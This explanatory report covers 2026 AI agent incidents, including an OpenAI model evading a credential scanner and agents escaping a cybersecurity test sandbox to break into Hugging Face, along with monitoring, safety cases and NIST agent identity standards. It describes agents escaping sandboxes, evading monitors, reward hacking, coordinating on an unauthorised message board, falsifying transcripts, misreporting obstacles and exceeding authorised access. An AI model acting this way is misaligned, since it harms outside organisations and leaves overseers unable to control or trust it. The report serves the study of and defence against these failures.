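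Both cases look like overeagerness. Two conflicting sets of instructions might explain why the model chose GitHub over Slack, but they do not excuse breaking out of the sandbox. OpenAI paused internal access because of "incidents like these" but does not say how many there were.

### How harmless steps can publish a secret

OpenAI concludes that safeguards have to consider what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. An invented case shows why. A finance director is planning a secret takeover of a firm in Lyon and asks the expense agent for a chart of the negotiators' travel costs. Only the finance team may see it. The agent works for several hours and takes these steps:

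| Step | Why a check on single actions might allow it |
|---|---|
| 1. It reads the negotiators' claims | Reading claims is its job |
| 2. It makes a table of trips by date and city | The table stays in its own working folder |
| 3. It copies the table to the design team's folder, where the chart software is | Agents may save files in company folders, and the file is called "chart data" |
| 4. It saves the finished chart in the same folder | The software saves charts there by default |
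| 5. It runs the design team's update script to fix a missing font | Designers run the script every day |

The script also copies everything in the folder to the company's public website. Anyone can now see that the negotiators went to Lyon nine times in a month.

A monitor that follows the whole trajectory could compare each step with the director's restriction. It should raise an alarm at step 3, when the data leaves the finance team, and it has to act before step 5 to prevent the damage. If it detects the leak later, it can only help explain what happened. The monitor also needs information on who can open the design team's folder and what the script does. Without this, even a complete record of the agent's actions may look harmless.

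Auto mode differs only in degree. Anthropic's classifier also receives the user's messages, so it could detect the director's restriction. But its task is to judge the current action, and running a routine script seems reasonable unless something prompts the classifier to check where the chart came from.

### Four changes before access returned

OpenAI first turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations, aiming for tasks similar in kind and length to those in real use. It reports that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in practice, but gives no figures for either.

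OpenAI used the same method for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

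A test like this is good for checking that a known failure has not come back. It is much weaker evidence about other failures, because developers know what they have to fix. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its target in OpenAI's test, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found it more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic finds no convincing evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and cannot rule out that it only pretends to share its developers' aims.

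OpenAI next changed the model's training. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so OpenAI trained the new one to retain them, and reports that it then stayed aligned for longer. In the Lyon example, such training would help the agent remember a restriction the director mentioned six hours earlier. It would not have been enough in the credential case, where the model knew about the scanner and deliberately evaded it. OpenAI mentions memory only as one example of its alignment work, so it may also have trained the model against deliberate evasion.

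The new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and may let the session continue if the alarm was false.

This gives the final decision to the person who wants the task finished. Testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which gives some reason to worry. Users may pay more attention to a rare alarm about a specific problem than to frequent routine prompts, but OpenAI does not report how often users overruled the monitor or how often they were right to do so.

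OpenAI also does not specify whether the monitor reads the model's reasoning. In the credential case, the reasoning would have revealed the plan at once. But a monitor that reads an agent's explanations is easier to persuade, which is why Anthropic withholds them from its classifier. Shavit and colleagues pointed out a related danger in 2023, that text that hijacks the agent could also hijack its monitor.

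Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect a long session, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. This should help someone who has just received an alarm, but it is less useful as a routine check because few people will read the record of a task that ran for days. Shavit and colleagues had expected agents' reasoning to grow too long for users to follow, so they suggested automatic monitoring.

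### The test that preceded the return

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. The replays were inexact because the model does not always act the same way twice and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

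OpenAI describes three of the missed actions, and some readers may find "low severity" generous:

- The model started a second coding agent with its permission checks switched off, although the task did not require this.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines assigned to its user. It also tried, without success, to get into machines belonging to other employees, for no good reason.
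- When its commands stopped responding, it issued one that would have ended every process it had the power to end on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

Little or no harm followed. But in the last two cases this was partly due to other barriers or luck, and OpenAI does not explain whether it graded severity by what happened or what could have happened. If an employee tried to enter a colleague's machine, that would be serious.

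The published account contains very few numbers. Apart from the hour the model spent on its escape and the contest records, it gives only rough durations, such as the "several weeks" since access returned, in which OpenAI saw no serious circumvention. It omits the number of users, sessions and incidents, the dates of the pause, and the size of the replay set. It also omits the share of misaligned actions caught before and after the changes, and the rate of false alarms, though OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 5 to 15 catches out of 50 or from 25 to 49, and a company would have good reason to treat those results differently.

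Another weakness of the replay set is that it may overlap with the observed failures OpenAI used to build its new evaluations, because it is drawn from environments where the model had failed before. If it does, the safeguards had an advantage in the test that they would lack against new kinds of failure. Apollo Research avoided this problem when it tested auto mode by withholding some of its attacks from Anthropic. OpenAI does not mention any outside check of the replay or say what result would have kept the model out of use.

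By September OpenAI had more data, at least for GPT-6 Astra. It ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding agent, Codex, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also extended monitoring like its internal system to all customer work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, which takes significant computing power. The simulation is much broader than the July replay, but the number of flags still can't be determined from a relative figure.

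### Is it right to learn from deployment?

OpenAI takes the case as general support for what it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system to a few people, monitors it, fixes problems and only then widens access. This approach was already part of its safety policy in December 2023, when OpenAI (2023) credited it with improving the company's safety procedures.

Test conditions never fully match real use. Developers choose test tasks in advance, so the tests mostly cover failures that people have already imagined. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, so tests developed on those models could easily have been too short to reveal how a more persistent model fails. Since some failures will appear only in use, it is better to find them while few people have access and the developer can still withdraw the system.

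Critics can reply that this approach finds failures only after someone has been exposed to them. The participants in the speedrun never agreed to take part in OpenAI's trial, and closing the submission did not undo its effects. The leak was a training technique that other people were glad to have, but if it had been a customer's medical records, a quick response would have done little to repair the harm.

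Some details of the case weaken OpenAI's argument somewhat. The speedrun escape happened during an evaluation, not ordinary internal use, so a longer test in a better-isolated environment might have revealed the same behaviour without the publication. This kind of failure was also foreseeable, since OpenAI had expressed doubt in a 2023 paper that sandboxes would be reliable. No fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, but developers should still test for the failures they already expect.

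The case for iterative deployment is therefore strongest when the first failure is likely to be small, visible and reversible. OpenAI's monitoring helped make failures visible. Whether they can be reversed depends more on what the agent can access, which a developer can limit before anyone uses the system.

### What limited internal use can show

Internal use has advantages as a trial. Employees give the model real tasks, which can run for days, and they know whom to tell when something looks wrong. The developer can examine the full record of what the model did and withdraw it without breaking a promise to customers.

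A small trial limits the harm a model can do, but it is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If the model does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 long sessions, employees who run 200 sessions have only an 18% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), assuming that the sessions are independent and that nobody overlooks the failure. After a public release, a million sessions would contain about 1,000 such failures.

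Employees also understand the model better than most customers would, and they rarely try to abuse it. OpenAI's files probably contain fewer planted instructions than the open web. A successful internal trial is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist prompt injection or stay safe when a customer gives it too many permissions.

Internal use is not always the safer option, because an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach unreleased models, research code and colleagues' machines, which an agent in a customer's browser cannot. Formal rules for internal use are still limited. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers models that the company releases to others, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model circumventing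 oversight. The long-running model seems to fit this exception, though OpenAI's account of the case does not mention the framework.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests the model also failed to tell users accurately what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor.

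Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain described balancing the two as difficult. When the system rejects a hotel claim, for example, the expense agent gives up if it is lazy and looks for a manager's password if it is too persistent. Training that rewards only finished claims would favour the password search, so developers also have to reward stopping to ask.

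The standard OpenAI applied is hard to reconstruct. According to its governance framework, the company deploys a model only if the risks that remain after safeguards are acceptable, and it documents why it considers them acceptable, much as a safety case would. But the framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. None of these tiers limits how often a model may exceed its authority. Jain said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which suggests a separate and perhaps lower standard for internal use. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra.

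OpenAI usually publishes far more about the models it releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users, internal deployment and tests by outsiders. OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public mostly knows about the model's failures from press interviews. This is unfortunate, because other developers could learn more from failed tests than from passed ones.

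Still, the decision is one of the clearest cases so far of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI abandoned a launch just before its developer conference and, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, gave no new date.

### What OpenAI released afterwards

OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse and to keep refining it. On 7 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a test called "Blocker Deception", which does not appear in the contents of the September system card. The name suggests that the test checks whether a model conceals obstacles it met, though OpenAI may have developed it for reasons unrelated to GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, another model from the same generation, followed on 26 October with its own safety documentation, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

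On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, recommending it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* for users' hardest projects. It is unclear whether this is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a separately trained model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

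OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was poor reporting. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness that it had refused to accept in September. Outsiders cannot tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or a published threshold.

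The new model may be more cautious about scope. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that it may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI advises developers to tell it to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions but to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. A developer who leaves out the instruction to check could bring back some of the old problem.

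The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, in at least some tests. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for the release and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. thezvi expects monitors that see both reasoning and actions to catch some escape attempts for now, but doubts that reading the reasoning will remain useful where it matters most. The long-running model stated that it was getting round a scanner, but a later model may do so without disclosing it.

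## Agents that reached outside systems without permission in 2026, and what changed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. They took private code and login credentials from the company, whereas OpenAI's long-running model had only leaked a training technique.

### The attack on Hugging Face

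The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, partly by using login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

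OpenAI let two outside organisations, the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a message board that the agents set up without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

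Many of these agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI and METR explain the agents' motive a little differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing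 Hugging Face.

Keeping the answers off the internet is enough if agents are looking only for answers, but agents trying to learn how their work will be scored could target any system that might hold a clue.

Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. This behaviour resembles overeagerness, but researchers call it reward hacking because the agents were pursuing a passing score instead of the result OpenAI wanted.

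METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions but admits that it considered, while drafting, whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

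The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants longer investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address it. For July, the public has only OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed.

### Two months of warnings

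On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the package server, asking other agents for a file it lacked. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server. At about that time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

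Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and set off another alert. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. This was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

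Anthropic had cases similar to OpenAI's. It disclosed that Claude had breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces these breaches to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

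The table measures each delay from the first known intrusion.

| Incident | Setting | How the agents got through | Time to detection | Time to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | Cybersecurity evaluation | An unknown flaw and a login that many agents shared | 1 day to an alert, 9 days until OpenAI recognised the takeover | 10 days until OpenAI told the server software's maker |
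| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Cybersecurity evaluation | Unknown flaws, exposed credentials | 8 days to an alert, 9 days until OpenAI linked it to its agents | 9 days to Hugging Face, 10 days to the public |
| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | Cybersecurity evaluations | Misconfigured tests | At most 4 months | At most 4 months to the public |
| OpenAI's research model, 20 September | Training run | An error in network settings | Within a day, judging by the length of the pause that followed | Public the same month |

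Hugging Face therefore knew it was under attack several days before OpenAI knew who was attacking. An alert about an attack by different agents on OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to the answer. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer.

OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Not all of these organisations necessarily suffered a breach. In September OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt rules on incident reporting, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported.

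### What "misconfigured" explains

In the September case, a research model got limited internet access by using an error in OpenAI's settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that an agent reached a public chatbot.

"Misconfigured" fits the July case less well, because the agents found flaws that the maker of the server software didn't know about. OpenAI had still made some poor choices. Many agents shared one login to the package server, a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible, and the monitoring OpenAI used for its coding agents did not cover most research work.

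None of this explains why the agents used the server's flaws to leave the sandbox. Many of OpenAI's earlier models returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them. If the July agents had done so and reported that their tasks looked impossible, the flaws would have remained a maintenance problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

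The agents had probably learned some of this behaviour from earlier faults in their training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and was rewarded in training for the result. OpenAI's review found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure both increased over the training runs behind the July incident. A faulty training environment can therefore create a habit that later appears in a different environment, and repairing the package server does not remove that habit.

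A model's harness and instructions also affect its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the July agents would have been much less dangerous as ordinary products, but a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a test of that size. If each agent's chance of escaping fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 agents ran independently, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one escaped, and if the agents shared a message board, it could tell the others how.

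Finally, people made mistakes of their own. The staff who received the alert on 27 June knew about the message board and let the test continue, a decision that better sandboxes would not have changed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's first steps, on 20 July, were to block ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound traffic from its research sandboxes and begin requiring a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the agent's code from the real one) for all such work. It later removed the package server from that environment.

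Other pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

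| What OpenAI stopped | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 19–20 July | It stayed off, and lower-risk cybersecurity tests needed clearance before they could restart |
| The research model behind most of the attack | 25 July | OpenAI moved its weights to restricted storage |
| Model use in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | After the incident | OpenAI restored a more limited version, one workload at a time |
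| RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed after work on isolation, attack tests and monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | On hold in August | It restarted on 28 August, after smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October, after attack tests and repairs |

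OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely breaches of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

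The second 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, because uncertainty is now a reason to stop. The rule still depends on staff recognising a real alarm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because the monitors' developers already knew about the attack.

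By November OpenAI also had a central stop control. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the control can halt further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The human part of the response can take up to about an hour under the two 30-minute targets. That would have been fast enough in July, when more than eleven hours passed between the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server and the first command an agent ran on one, but a more capable agent may leave less time.

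### The evidence for ending the September pause

Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environment. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's settings. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the live internet or communicated with agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate them from. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training 11 days after the pause began.

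This is better evidence than a promise to be more careful, because the attackers had abilities similar to those of the models OpenAI wanted to contain. But OpenAI reported only that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Difficult routes may still exist. Easy routes that the monitors would detect may exist too, and those are acceptable only if someone can stop the agent in time.

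There was also some reason to doubt the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

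Some restrictions remained after the restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training the company's most capable models without live internet access as the responsible approach for now. OpenAI also continues to test its containment with teams of its strongest models. For its Astra model, it had added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic decided this independently of any security incident, so it should not count as a response to the breaches.

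### How a safety case works

Each of these restarts involved a judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable. A safety case sets out such a judgement so that others can challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. The paper proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including to train, and to deploy.

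A safety case has three main parts. The claim specifies what is safe, for which use and under which conditions. The argument divides the claim into smaller ones, with reasons why they are sufficient together. The evidence, such as test results, access records or a mathematical proof, supports each smaller claim.

For example, a company might claim that its expense agent will not pay anyone the employee has not approved. It could argue that the agent can pay only through one tool, that this tool accepts only listed accounts, and that only the employee can change the list. As evidence, it could provide the tool's code, the access settings and the results of several hundred attempts to get round them.

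Reviewers look for reasons that would defeat each part:

- One payment to an unapproved account shows that the claim is false.
- A second payment tool defeats the argument, even if everything known about the first is true.
- A change to the software after the tests weakens the evidence, because the results describe an earlier version.

The distinction helps people decide what to fix. If an argument overlooked the second payment tool, more tests of the first will not fix it. Weak evidence does not show that the agent is dangerous, and the company may only need to run its tests again.

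### A short safety case for a training run

No amount of testing can establish that a probability is zero, so testing cannot support a claim such as "this training run cannot affect outside systems". A developer could instead use evidence to support a claim that names the model and the environment, and sets a limit on the chance that any agent gains access to an outside system or changes anything there before the run ends.

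The argument below is an illustration. It has four parts, and the last column compares them with the events of 2026.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have no route out | Network records, and attacks by agents at least as capable | An overlooked shared service or a wrong setting | Agents used a package server in July and a DNS error in September |
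| Agents rarely try to get out | Tests with blocked tools and impossible tasks | Attempts in the records of current training | Agents had tried since May |
| Staff can stop an attempt in time | Unannounced drills with staged escapes | A missed alert, or a person who decides not to act | Staff let the test continue on 27 June |
| Earlier runs left nothing that helps agents escape | A clean rebuild and fresh credentials | Old secrets or messages within the agents' reach | On 19 July agents regained control of a server with secrets left by others |

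When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, it had evidence for only part of this argument. The first claim was defensible because OpenAI had rebuilt the server and closed the known routes. The second claim was already false, and the alert of 27 June had put the third in serious doubt. A reviewer who insisted on support for every claim should have refused the restart.

At the time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. If they had written the safety case, they might have called the July outage a solved security problem and left out the agents' behaviour. A template cannot prevent that omission, but a reviewer who had read the agents' messages might have caught it.

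The safeguards also depend on one another, since an agent able to find an unknown route may be better at avoiding the monitor too. As with Chrome's layered defences, a developer therefore cannot calculate the overall risk by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates. The argument must include evidence about how they fail together.

Developers can also easily overstate the evidence from attack tests. Even if 300 independent escape attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be about 1%, or 100 escapes in a run with 10,000 attempts. To claim a much lower risk, the developer would need more trials, fewer agents or an environment with fewer connections to attack.

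Training poses a further problem because the model changes during the run. A safety case written on the first day relies mostly on evidence about earlier versions, and in OpenAI's runs, infrastructure probing increased as training went on. The case should therefore expire after a set amount of training, or as soon as monitors record a forbidden attempt, and need new evidence before the run can continue.

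### OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of ability bring new kinds of complexity.

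The proposal covers how developers train, contain and monitor models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would clean up their training tasks, penalise models for exploiting the test environment and set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests. They would also use versions of the model in training to attack its sandbox, subject to a safety analysis.

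Some of these measures directly address July's failures. Cleaner tasks would have removed one cause of the cheating. OpenAI also wants developers to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. METR had found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which gives investigators good reason to want tamper-proof records. But write-once storage protects a record only after it arrives, so if an agent falsifies its account of an action before then, the storage will preserve the false version.

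Senior managers would be responsible for the decision. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several of them would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The safety case and any incidents would count in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff had already investigated the alert. The August rule is more relevant, because it requires staff to pause unless they can show that the alarm is false. A veto would have helped only if one of the managers had known about the message board and taken it seriously.

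A larger weakness is that the proposal covers RL training but not internal or external deployment, and the Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation. The research model had learned some of the relevant behaviour in training, so a strict review might have stopped it earlier. But a developer that required safety cases only for training runs could still start a dangerous evaluation without one. OpenAI's November account is broader and includes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

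*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, and defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's September guidelines do not meet that definition, because they mostly list safeguards, and a developer could adopt every one without showing that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI could reply that it offered them as initial guidelines for what a safety case should contain, and that waiting for the rigour of aviation would leave current training runs with no written argument. That is a fair defence of starting now, but it also makes calling the first documents incomplete more important.

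By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. Reviewers could learn much more from a published example, especially one that led the company to refuse or restart a run.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed a wider requirement, InfoCom reported on 1 December. Companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of ability. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

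## Governments: identity standards for agents and guidance for those who deploy them

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI built or tested the agents that attacked it. Most organisations that deal with agents did not build them either, though their problems are usually more ordinary. For example, when a traveller's agent asks a hotel for a copy of a bill, the hotel has to decide whether the traveller really sent the agent and what information the agent may see.

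An agent that deals with a thousand hotels cannot easily support a different identity check for each one. Governments can help companies agree on shared standards. They also advise organisations that want to use agents but lack an AI company's expertise.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the aim is for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely on their users' behalf and work together across different systems. NIST also hopes to cement American dominance in the technology.

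NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three strands:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also works in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** Protocols are agreed formats through which agents communicate with tools and with one another. NIST looks for obstacles that keep different companies' agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
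- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could also help customers compare products.

NIST began with consultations. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported that in January CAISI had asked how companies measure and improve agent security, with answers due by 9 March. Companies had until 20 March to register interest in listening sessions for particular sectors.

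The most specific proposal is a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which tests security methods with commercial products. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the proposed project would demonstrate identity controls for agents in the centre's labs and produce a practical guide.

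The table separates consultations and drafts from finished work, as of mid-November 2026.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Consultation, closed in March |
| Sector listening sessions | Consultation, registration closed in March |
| Concept paper on agent identity | Draft |
| Project to demonstrate agent identity | Proposal, without a draft project description |
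| NISTIR 8587, on managing access tokens | Draft |
| Practices for control incidents | Published in October, voluntary |

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarizes them and offers an online resource hub, but the centre is still collecting comments to decide whether a demonstration is the right approach. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term American agencies now use for AI.) Nine months after the concept paper, the project was therefore still far from producing a standard.

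### How an agent proves who it is and what it may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Delegation lets one party use some of another's permissions to act on its behalf. A credential is whatever a person or program presents as proof, such as a password or a token (a digital pass).

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two people who co-wrote the concept paper, describes giving an agent your own password as a common pattern and a bad idea. The agent can then do everything its user can, and the log cannot show whether the agent or the user took an action.

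Companies often give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that let any program that has them use a service. These keys are not proof of who is using them, and people leave them in settings files and logs where others can find them.

Established standards offer better options. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that it can prove cryptographically. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives a token instead, which can be set to expire after, for example, ten minutes, so it is of little use to someone who finds it later. An additional method, DPoP, requires the program to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

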